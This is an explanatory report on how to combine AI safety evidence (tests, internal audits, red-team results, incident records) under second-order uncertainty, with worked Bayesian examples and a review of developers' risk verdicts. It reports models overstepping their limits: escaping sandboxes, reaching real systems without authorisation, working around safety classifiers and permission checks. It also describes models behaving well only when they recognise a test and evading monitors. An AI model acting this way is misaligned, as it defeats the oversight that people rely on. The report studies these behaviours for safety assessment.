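# Combining Evidence About AI Safety Under Second-Order Uncertainty

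## The problem of combining safety evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether an AI model is safe to use. Behavioural tests record what the model does in set situations. Audits of its internals look for signs of trouble in the network's computations that its behaviour does not show. Red teams attack the model to try to provoke bad behaviour before real adversaries do. Incident records list what went wrong once people were using the model. These results have no common unit and often disagree. Combining them means reaching one judgement about the model and stating how well founded that judgement is.

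Engineers, statisticians and philosophers have developed formal methods for combining evidence, most of them before anyone needed them for AI. The methods differ on the fairly basic question of whether a single probability can express both what the evidence favours and how much evidence there is.

### Safety claims and safety cases

A safety claim is the proposition that the evidence has to settle, such as that a model will not sabotage the people overseeing it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes its definition from a British defence standard, which ties a safety case to "a given application in a given environment". *Safety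 cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) keeps that restriction when applying the idea to the most capable AI models. The restriction matters because a good case for letting a model write code inside one company does not show that it would be safe to let the model run a power grid.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) divide a safety case into claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements about properties of the system or its surroundings. Evidence consists of observations, measurements or experiments that justify particular claims, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from those claims to the top-level claim.

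Google DeepMind has published a safety case of this kind for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers analyzed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They describe an argument in two parts. The first is that severe harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running. The second is that the model lacks at least one of these, as evidenced by its performance on proxy tasks.

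The reviewers thought the tasks should be judged by how strongly their outcomes support the claim of inability, not by pass or fail alone. They also questioned the half of the argument that the tests do not address, which is that a model would need top human stealth to cause major damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and nobody involved needed stealth. If one bad change can do that much damage under ordinary oversight, a model might be able to do the same without top human stealth, and even perfect scores on the stealth tests would leave the top claim open to doubt.

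### Why tests alone are not enough

Testing takes too long to support very demanding safety claims. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliners, where critical failures must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the best estimate of its chance of running another *n* hours without failing is about 50%. To support a claim about a billion hours, engineers would therefore need to test for about a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, the test would take more than a century.

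Regulators can certify airliners because engineers have other evidence before testing begins. Suppose that design reviews and mathematical checks of the software have made them 95% confident that it contains no critical faults. Then *n* hours of testing without failure support an expectation of about 10*n* more failure-free hours, about ten times as many as the testing would support alone. One kind of evidence can change how strongly another supports a conclusion, which is a large part of why people combine them.

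Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers use the term "safety case" without enough evidence from how the system was engineered. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. In their reading, much of the work on AI safety cases argues mainly that the developer looked for problems at the point of deployment and found none.

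AISI expects safety cases for AI to draw on a wider mix of experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, facts about the company and the setting of use, and failed attempts by a red team to break the safeguards. A failed attack is informative only to the extent that the attackers were capable and motivated, so a safety case also needs evidence that they were. Some faults may not appear until after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, relying on outdated information. Claims about sabotage raise a difficulty that aircraft parts do not, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts. This problem, called evaluation awareness, is one reason to examine the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

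### How well founded is a probability?

A safety claim is usually a yes-or-no statement, but the evidence seldom justifies an unqualified yes. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past predictions of this kind have been wrong one time in twenty, the forecaster can attach 95% confidence to the forecast. That confidence describes how reliable the forecasting is and is separate from the forecast itself.

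A forecaster who misses once in 20 forecasts is right 95% of the time, and so is one who misses 100 times in 2,000. Most people would trust the 95% figure more if it came from the longer record. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty of this kind, about how well founded a probability or degree of belief is, as distinct from the probability itself.

A standard piece of mathematics makes the difference visible. Let *p* be the unknown rate at which a model behaves as intended in some type of test scenario. A Beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), spreads belief over all the values *p* might have. Its average, which serves as the probability that the model will behave well in the next scenario, is

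*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Each success adds one to *a* and each failure adds one to *b*. Beta(1, 1) treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is one way to describe the beliefs of an assessor who has seen no tests. After 49 successes and 49 failures, the same assessor holds Beta(50, 50).

| Belief about *p* | Probability of success next time | Range holding the middle 95% of belief | Probability after one more failure |
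|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.025 to 0.975 | 1/3, about 0.33 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.5 | about 0.40 to 0.60 | 50/101, about 0.495 |

Both assessors would give 0.5 if asked for a number. A single failure would lower the untested estimate to 0.33 but barely change the well-tested one. Someone deciding about a release would surely want to know which estimate they have, because another afternoon of testing could change the decision if the estimate is untested, but almost certainly could not if it is well tested.

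### Balance and weight

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the classic statement of this distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight of evidence depends on how much relevant evidence there is in total. A relevant new finding always adds weight, but it can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. Keynes metaphorically described weight as the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and probability as the difference between them.

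Keynes's example uses two urns. One holds black and white balls in equal numbers. The other holds them in an unknown proportion, with no reason to expect one colour more than the other. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both urns, but that figure has more weight for the urn whose contents are known.

Keynes denied that a weightier probability is more likely to be correct. He took a probability to state how far certain premises support a conclusion, and such a statement can be accurate even when the premises contain little evidence. He also denied that weight is the same as a narrow spread. More evidence usually narrows the spread, as in the table above, but it can also widen it. For example, Beta(19, 1) has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.048. Five failures in a row turn it into Beta(19, 6), with a mean of 0.76 and a standard deviation of about 0.084,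 so the assessor has more evidence but a wider range of plausible rates. For Beta distributions, the total *a* + *b* is a better proxy for weight than the spread is, because it can only grow as evidence is added.

Keynes doubted that the idea had much practical significance, and he could find no clear principle for when to stop collecting evidence and act. His doubt still has some force, because a developer who learns that the evidence is thin still needs a rule for deciding whether to release the model, hold it back or run more tests.

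The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that evidence can be balanced because there is hardly any of it, or because there is plenty and it conflicts. If one witness reports that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness reports that it favours tails, a probability near one half may be reasonable, as it is for a coin nobody has examined. But the next step for the unexamined coin is to toss it, whereas somebody should find out why the witnesses disagree.

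The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a reply from defenders of ordinary probability, who say that weight shows up in resilience, meaning how little a probability moves when new evidence arrives. The Beta comparison largely supports this reply. The whole distribution distinguishes an untested 0.5 from a well-tested one, but that information is lost when somebody reports only the average.

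### Chance and ignorance

Second-order uncertainty is easy to confuse with randomness. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate uncertainty *in* the world (aleatoric), such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, from uncertainty *about* the world (epistemic), such as whether the evidence for some property is conclusive. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, describe aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain even if the true probabilities were known.

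Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000, at random. Someone who knew that rate exactly still could not tell whether the model will sabotage tomorrow's task, and more testing would not help. In practice, nobody knows the rate. It might be zero, or it might jump as soon as the model handles real passwords instead of fake ones. Second-order uncertainty is uncertainty of this second kind, which comes from ignorance and can be reduced by evidence.

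Aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, are not always easy to separate. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) cites machine learning work in which the calculated amounts of the two were highly correlated, which casts doubt on the formulas meant to separate them. The distinction itself still holds, as the difference between a coin known to be fair and a coin nobody has tossed shows.

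### When agreement is worth less than it looks

Two test suites that both clear a model seem better than one. How much better depends on whether their results are conditionally independent, which means that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one result tells nothing more about the other. In symbols, with *S* for the safety claim and *A* and *B* for passes on the two suites,

P(*A* and *B* | *S*) = P(*A* | *S*) × P(*B* | *S*),

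and the same has to hold with "not *S*" in place of *S*.

Keynes described a similar problem in which two witnesses report on the same event. If a listener already knew what happened, hearing one report need not make a similar report from the other witness any more likely. A listener who does not know what happened should expect the reports to be similar because both depend on the event, which is why their agreement is informative. But if the witnesses talked beforehand, their conversation could explain the agreement instead.

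The results of two test suites can be dependent if the same AI model grades both. Suppose the grader overlooks some subtle form of sabotage. An unsafe model that favours this form will pass both suites. Even if we knew that the model was unsafe, learning that it had passed one suite would give us more reason to expect it to pass the other. The passes are therefore not conditionally independent, and treating them as if they were counts some of the same evidence twice.

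### One example for five methods

This report uses an invented example to compare the methods on equal terms. The safety claim is that a model will not sabotage its overseers in deployment, and three sources of evidence bear on it.

| Source | What it is | Direction | Strength | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suite A | Behavioural tests | For the claim | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suite B | More behavioural tests, with the same scenario generator and the same grading model as A | For the claim | 0.7 | 0.3 |
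| Audit C | Examination of the model's internals | Against the claim | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Readers used to ordinary probability are likely to misread the last column. Suite A's 0.2 is the part of the assessment that A leaves open, perhaps because the scenarios were artificial or the grader was unreliable. It favours neither side, so it is not a 20% chance that the model is a saboteur, and the 0.8 is not the probability that the model is safe. The table also omits the base rate, which is the probability of the claim before any of this evidence came in, and the rate at which unsafe models would pass Suite A. Some methods need numbers like these, so their users have to get them from another source.

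We cannot tell from the figures whether Audit C raised a false alarm or caught something that both suites miss.

For every method, we can ask what result it gives when evidence is missing, as it would be if nobody had carried out Audit C; when sources conflict, as A and C do; and when sources share a flaw, as A and B might because they use the same generator and grader.

The five methods, in a sentence each:

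- A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with conditional probabilities attached, from which one calculates the probability of the claim given all the results.
- Dempster–Shafer theory gives shares of belief to sets of possibilities, so that some of the belief can stay on "safe or unsafe" without favouring either.
- Subjective logic writes each source's report as an amount of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that sum to one, together with a base rate, and supplies operations for merging such reports.
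- The method of imprecise probabilities replaces the single probability with the set of all those that the evidence leaves open, and gives the lowest and the highest.
- Baconian confidence, after the philosopher Francis Bacon, grows as assessors rule out specific reasons for doubting the claim, and it does not behave like a probability.

Safety engineers already have some experience with most of these methods. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) cites earlier work that applied Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory, subjective logic and eliminative induction (the reasoning behind Baconian confidence) to safety assessment. Some engineers in the wider field use imprecise probabilities.

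## How AI developers combine evaluation results today

AI developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards, long reports released alongside a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes risk reports, in which it argues that those models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These cover risks including misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers usually give numbers for individual test results but state the overall verdict in a word or two.

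### The evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as "low" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the system card section by section in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card's evidence on alignment includes cheating during training, behaviour in pilot use, an automated behavioural audit, escapes from sandboxes (closed test environments), honesty, tests by AISI, examination of model internals, and the model's ability to evade oversight.

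Three of the results show why the evidence is hard to add up.

| Evidence | Result for Mythos 5.2 | Earlier models | Bearing on the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox | Used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5: 39% | Favourable compared with Mythos 5 |
| The model's own remarks during tests | Voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models | Lower | Makes good test results less informative |
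| Readings of the model's internals during the automated audit | Awareness of being tested linked to a choice or action in 43% of transcripts | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35% | Makes good test results less informative |

The fall from 39% to about 3% is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that more often recognises tests might behave better in them for that reason. The 43% figure is from the system card, as cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The last two rows are therefore reasons to conclude less from the first row, not direct evidence that the model is unsafe.

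The previous model's results were also mixed. In the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that internal monitoring had caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, but in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and no long-term strategic deception. The model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on the automated audit, but better than Mythos 5. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. The model was also among the best Anthropic had tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor.

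That last finding affects how to interpret the 0.01%, because a low count from a monitor is less reassuring if the model is good at avoiding monitors. Somebody has to judge how much less reassuring it is.

Anthropic made a similar judgement about a test of influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, with scores too near the top to be informative, and because the targets were simulated people. That seems defensible, but it gives this result very little weight, and another assessor might have decided differently.

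### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic set out its full argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) of August and updates it when it releases a new model. Mowshowitz describes the alignment risk section for Mythos 5.2 as a "delta", a change to an existing assessment. In August the argument consisted of eight claims, which in plain words are roughly these:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
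2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is pervasive, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatened a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to prevent it.
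6. If unnoticed pervasive misalignment did so, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent it.
7. Anthropic has considered the relevant threats well enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low.

Anthropic then assesses particular pathways to harm, lists the limitations of the analysis and gives an overall assessment. The pathways in its February risk report included a model sabotaging research at another AI developer and a model sabotaging decisions in a major government. The August report also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

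The combining is easiest to see in claim 3, for which Anthropic gives four reasons. It concludes that unnoticed pervasive misalignment is "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with adversarially designed training processes, "somewhat unlikely" based on the specific training that these models received, and "unlikely" based on its assessment of their alignment. Its overall conclusion is "very unlikely", which is stronger than any of the four. This makes sense if each reason adds something to the others, but how much they add depends on how much they overlap.

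Suppose, purely for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means one in three. Suppose also that an assessor who started at 50% would reach those figures on seeing each reason alone. Written as odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and one in three is 1 to 2. If the reasons are conditionally independent, the odds multiply:

1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64,

which is a probability of about 1.5%. If three of the reasons only repeat what one of the "unlikely" ones already contains, the probability stays at 20%. The same four grades can therefore support answers that differ by a factor of 13.

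Experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones probably both depend on alignment tests, which evaluation awareness could make unreliable. Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes. Readers can tell from this caveat that several sources might share a flaw, but not how much that possibility affected the verdict.

### What changed the verdict

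Anthropic has published verdicts of this kind since October 2025. The first appeared in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the company released with a review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Date | Models | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
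| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Anthropic states these verdicts without a probability or an interval. Its wording for Mythos Preview suggests that the scale was already too coarse, since the grade stayed the same even though the risk had risen.

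The grade changed in August, when Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On July 30 the company had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to it. AISI published a separate report on August 4. It had deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests, and in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic recounts in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

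The number of incidents a developer records depends on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a relevant set. After finding a fourth incident in August, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, although a blind spot common to Claude models could affect both the behaviour and Claude's review of it.

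In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic attributes the move from "very low" to "low" to "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. This could mean that its best estimate of the risk went up, or that the estimate stayed about the same but Anthropic trusted it less, which would be a change in second-order uncertainty. A one-word grade doesn't distinguish between the two. More testing might resolve doubt about the estimate, whereas a risk that really is higher calls for changes to the model or its safeguards.

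### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework assigns a committee to combine evidence. OpenAI sets thresholds in advance for some individual automated tests, and a score above a threshold indicates that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Slower, more detailed studies check the finding. The committee, called the Safety Advisory Group, then uses its judgment to weigh the evidence as a whole and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

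Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes closer to having a rule for combining evaluation results. It treats both stealth and situational awareness as necessary for severe harm, so showing that the model lacks either one is enough to make the case. Outsiders can check this reasoning, as the six reviewers did.

The rule combines statements that are either true or false. It doesn't specify how confident to be when a model does moderately well on both sets of tests. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that the model lacks the required stealth and 70% confident that it lacks the required situational awareness. If the two abilities are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. If a model tends to have both or neither, because both come from the same general intelligence, the chance could be as low as 70%.

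### Safety-case templates

Researchers have published several templates and sketches to help developers write safety cases for AI. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI company could argue that its controls would stop an AI agent working inside the company from leaking sensitive data, even if the agent tried. A red team first uses the model to attack the controls in a test environment. For the argument to hold, the red team must have drawn out the model's full ability to leak data, the controls must work at least as well in real use as in the test, and the developer must extrapolate cautiously from the test results to the probability of a leak.

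Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make a different argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They propose training a model through debates in which AI systems criticise each other's answers. The argument has four parts: the model has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it will stay honest during deployment, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

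In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025), red teams estimate how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards, and a quantitative model uses the result to estimate how much the safeguards reduce the risk from misuse.

The control and misuse templates produce numerical risk estimates, but these don't measure confidence in the arguments behind them. A developer might estimate a one in 10,000 chance of a leak but be only 80% sure that the red team was good enough for the estimate to be meaningful. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this kind of confidence for a safety case.

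Doubt about any one step matters more in an argument whose steps must all hold than in claim 3, where the reasons support one another. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the four parts of the debate argument, and the parts are independent, confidence that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If the developer doesn't know how the parts depend on one another, it can conclude only that this confidence lies between 60% and 90%.

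### The case for informal judgement

Defenders of informal judgement can reasonably say that formal methods need numbers nobody has. To calculate how much a passed test should lower the probability that a model is unsafe, an assessor has to know how often unsafe models would pass it. Suppose the assessor starts with a 10% probability that a model is unsafe, and that safe models always pass. A pass lowers that probability to about 1% if unsafe models pass one time in ten, but only to about 9% if they pass nine times in ten. Developers don't have a large collection of models that became unsafe by accident on which to measure this rate. They can build unsafe models on purpose, but those might behave differently.

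In that situation, a result such as "1.1%" would look more precise than it is. Readers would probably remember the figure and forget that it came from a guess, whereas a word like "low" shows that the estimate is rough. Keynes held that many probabilities have no numerical value.

Evaluators using judgement can also consider facts that the designers of a formula did not anticipate. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that the errors posed no significant safety risk for that model but showed a standard of rigour that would be insufficient for more capable ones. A formula based only on test scores would not have accounted for these errors.

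Mowshowitz gives a blunter account of how Anthropic assesses whether new models have crossed its risk thresholds: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He adds that this usually results in good decisions. But the record is short, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the assessments are right. A handful of models would most likely have caused no catastrophe whether the chance from each was one in 100 or one in 10,000.

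### The case against it

The main objection is that outsiders cannot reproduce the verdict. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which had mistakenly given the alignment risk as "low" when a later section gave it as "very low". Two months later, Anthropic changed its actual assessment between the same two grades. Readers could spot the mistake in the card by comparing the two passages, but they could not have worked out the correct grade from the test results, because there was no published rule for getting from the evidence to the grade.

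It is also hard to tell what evidence would change a developer's verdict. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 has not reached the higher threshold for biological weapons, but wants to know what higher test result would have led Anthropic to conclude that it had. If a company doesn't specify that result in advance, it can keep finding that each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. Commercial pressure makes this worse, because the people judging the evidence work for the company that wants to release the model.

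Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have found that the model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. He cites an estimate by METR that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Anthropic had reported in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. If the two measures are comparable, 1.9 falls just short of a doubling, but the range up to 3 extends well past it. Readers given a verdict based only on the 1.9 figure would not see how close the call was.

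The invented example has the same problem. One careful assessor might decide that Audit C was probably a false alarm because the model passed both test suites, and rate the risk as "low". Another might notice that the two suites share a scenario generator and a grading model, treat them as little more than one test, and rate the risk as "moderate". To find out where they disagree, they would have to write down the numbers that a Bayesian network needs: how often an unsafe model would pass Suite A, how often it would then also pass Suite B, and how often Audit C raises false alarms.

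## Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network turns numbers like these into a single probability for the claim. Many people who use the method think a single probability is enough if it is coherent, meaning that it obeys the rules of probability along with the assessor's other beliefs, and if the network includes how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Judea Pearl, who formalised Bayesian networks, argues in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013, first published in 1987) that ordinary probability models already distinguish a well-founded 0.5 from a shaky one, so nobody needs special notation. On this view, if two test suites share a flaw, the assessor should add the flaw to the network and recalculate.

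Barrett and colleagues also have a practical reason for wanting a probability for the top claim of a safety case. The probability would help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

The diagram has a node for each variable, and each variable has a limited number of states, such as safe and unsafe. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The arrows may not form a loop. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) also includes in its definition a conditional probability table for each node, which lists the probability of each of the node's states for every combination of its parents' states. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it.

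The probability of any complete set of states is the product of one entry from each table. Write *S* for "the model is safe", *A* and *B* for passes on the two suites, and *C* for an alarm from the audit. If arrows run from safety to each of the three results, and there are no other arrows, then

P(*S*, *A*, *B*, *C*) = P(*S*) × P(*A* | *S*) × P(*B* | *S*) × P(*C* | *S*).

The missing arrows are assumptions, so linking *A* and *B* only through *S* means assuming that the two results are conditionally independent given *S*. Leaving out arrows also reduces the number of probabilities needed to describe four yes-or-no variables from 15 in general to seven in this network.

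Bayesian networks become harder to use as they grow. A node with ten yes-or-no parents has a table with 1,024 rows, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists both filling in the numbers and doing the calculations as obstacles to scaling. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) uses a shortcut called a noisy-OR, which replaces the table with one strength for each parent and one figure for everything outside the model.

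### The three results taken as independent

The invented example gave strengths of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 but no pass rates. One way to get them is to treat the uncommitted part of each source as the chance that it would have given the same result even if the opposite were true. An unsafe model then passes Suite A with probability 0.2 and Suite B with probability 0.3, and Audit C raises a false alarm on a safe model with probability 0.4. We also assume that safe models always pass both suites and unsafe models always set off the audit.

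| Result | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes Suite A | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Passes Suite B | 1 | 0.3 | 3.33 |
| Audit C raises an alarm | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply in odds, because the odds on a claim after a result are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A prior probability of 0.5, which is itself a debatable way to represent ignorance, means odds of 1 to 1. So the three results give

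1 × 5 × 3.33 × 0.4 = 6.67,

or a probability of 6.67/7.67, about 0.87.

The probabilities of 1 in the table simplify the arithmetic, but they are too extreme for real use. If the audit always flagged unsafe models, a single clean audit would prove that a model was safe. A careful assessor would use a value like 0.98 instead.

### A hidden cause

The two suites use the same scenario generator, so a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the other. To represent this, the assessor adds a node for recognition, with an arrow from safety to recognition and arrows from recognition to both suites. Suppose an unsafe model has a 0.1 chance of recognising both suites, and passes both if it does.

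To see the effect of dependence alone, we should keep each suite's own pass rate where it was. An unsafe model that doesn't recognise the tests must then pass Suite A with probability 0.111 and Suite B with probability 0.222:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3.

Anyone who examined either suite by itself would notice no change. But the chance that an unsafe model passes both is now

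0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 × 0.222 = 0.122,

about twice the 0.06 that independence implied. The joint likelihood ratio for the two passes falls from 16.7 to 8.2. Multiplying by 0.4 for the audit gives odds of 3.27 and a probability of about 0.77.

A pass on Suite B is weaker evidence of safety once a model has passed Suite A. Half of the unsafe models that pass A recognised it (0.1 out of 0.2), so an unsafe model that has passed A passes B with probability 0.61, up from 0.3. This lowers the likelihood ratio of the pass on B from 3.3 to 1.6.

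More suites of the same kind would barely help. An unsafe model passes them all with probability at least 0.1, however many there are, because it has a 0.1 chance of recognising them. The joint likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/0.1 = 10, whereas five independent suites as good as Suite A would have a joint ratio of 3,125. With the alarm from Audit C included, more suites could raise the probability of safety from 0.77 to at most 0.8. Exceeding that limit would require evidence that stays reliable when the model recognises the test, or evidence that the chance of recognition is below 0.1.

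The calculation depends heavily on that 0.1, which nobody has measured in this example. If the true figure were 0.01, the limit would be 100.

### A network for testing software

Safety engineers had worked on flaws shared between sources of evidence long before AI models could recognise tests. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied a safety case supported by testing and by a formal proof that the software meets its specification. The proof is worth little if the specification is wrong. Testing relies on an oracle to decide whether each output is correct, so a wrong oracle leaves the test results worth little too. Engineers derive the oracle from the specification, so an error in one makes an error in the other more likely.

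Under one set of assumptions, testing alone and the proof alone each left a doubt of 0.12 about whether the software would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. Together they reduced the doubt to 0.045, but multiplying the two doubts as though they were independent would have given 0.014.

Under other assumptions, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the software from 0.996 to 0.668. Such a clean record can mean that the software is excellent or that the oracle can't detect failures, and here the probability of a faulty oracle rose from about 0.6% to 47%. Littlewood and Wright searched for assumptions that would produce such effects, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. Still, the same reasoning applies to a grading model that has never marked anything as sabotage.

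Bloomfield and Rushby adapt the network and assign probabilities to it. They assume that the specification is correct with probability 99%, and that the system is correct with probability 99% if the specification is correct and 50% if it isn't. The quality of the oracle also depends on the specification. They then add a check that the specification is testable, meaning that tests based on it are likely to reveal errors, and require a high score on this check before testing starts. In their model, the check lowers the probability that an incorrect system passes its tests from 33% to 13%, and raises the probability that a correct system passes from 98.5% to 99.5%. It does this by making a good oracle more likely, without adding any tests.

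The published table doesn't quite match these results. It gives an incorrect system a 5% chance of passing with a correct oracle and a 30% chance with a bad one, and no mixture of 5% and 30% can equal 33%. Raising the 30% entry to about 86% reproduces both published figures. With the entry as printed, the results are about 14% without the check and 8% with it. The check helps either way, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their inputs were "plucked from the air". But the mismatch illustrates how hard it is to tell from a network's output whether its tables are right.

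### From a safety case to a network

Bloomfield and Rushby think software can't automatically turn a written safety case into a Bayesian network. A safety case shows which claims support which others, but it usually leaves out the dependencies among the supporting claims, so somebody has to work those out. They recommend networks only for the parts of an argument where the dependencies are complicated, and simpler calculations elsewhere.

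Nešić and colleagues build a network from a structured safety case, but use it to calculate only a lower limit on the probability that the conclusion is true. An ordinary network also needs the probability that a conclusion is true when one or more of its premises are false. Experts can rarely estimate this well, and if they guess too high, the conclusion can still look probable after a crucial premise has failed, as some counterexamples to published network patterns show. Nešić and colleagues therefore leave out the cases where a premise is false.

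Suppose that two premises are both true with probability 0.72, and that the conclusion then holds with probability 0.95. The lower limit on the conclusion's probability is 0.72 × 0.95, or 0.68. An assessor who guessed that the conclusion would hold half the time when the premises are not both true would add 0.28 × 0.5, or 0.14, and get 0.82. The extra 0.14 comes entirely from that guess, which seems a poor basis for a release decision. The drawback of using the lower limit is that a low value might mean that the conclusion is probably false, or only that this argument does little to support it.

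### Uncertainty about the entries

Most objections to Bayesian networks are about the numbers in the tables. The simplest response is a sensitivity analysis, in which the assessor changes one entry at a time and recalculates. In the invented example, with the hidden cause included, the answer before any changes is 0.77.

| Entry | Original value | New value | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
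| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the suites | 0.1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Chance that an unsafe model recognises the suites | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Audit C's false alarm rate | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Audit C's false alarm rate | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

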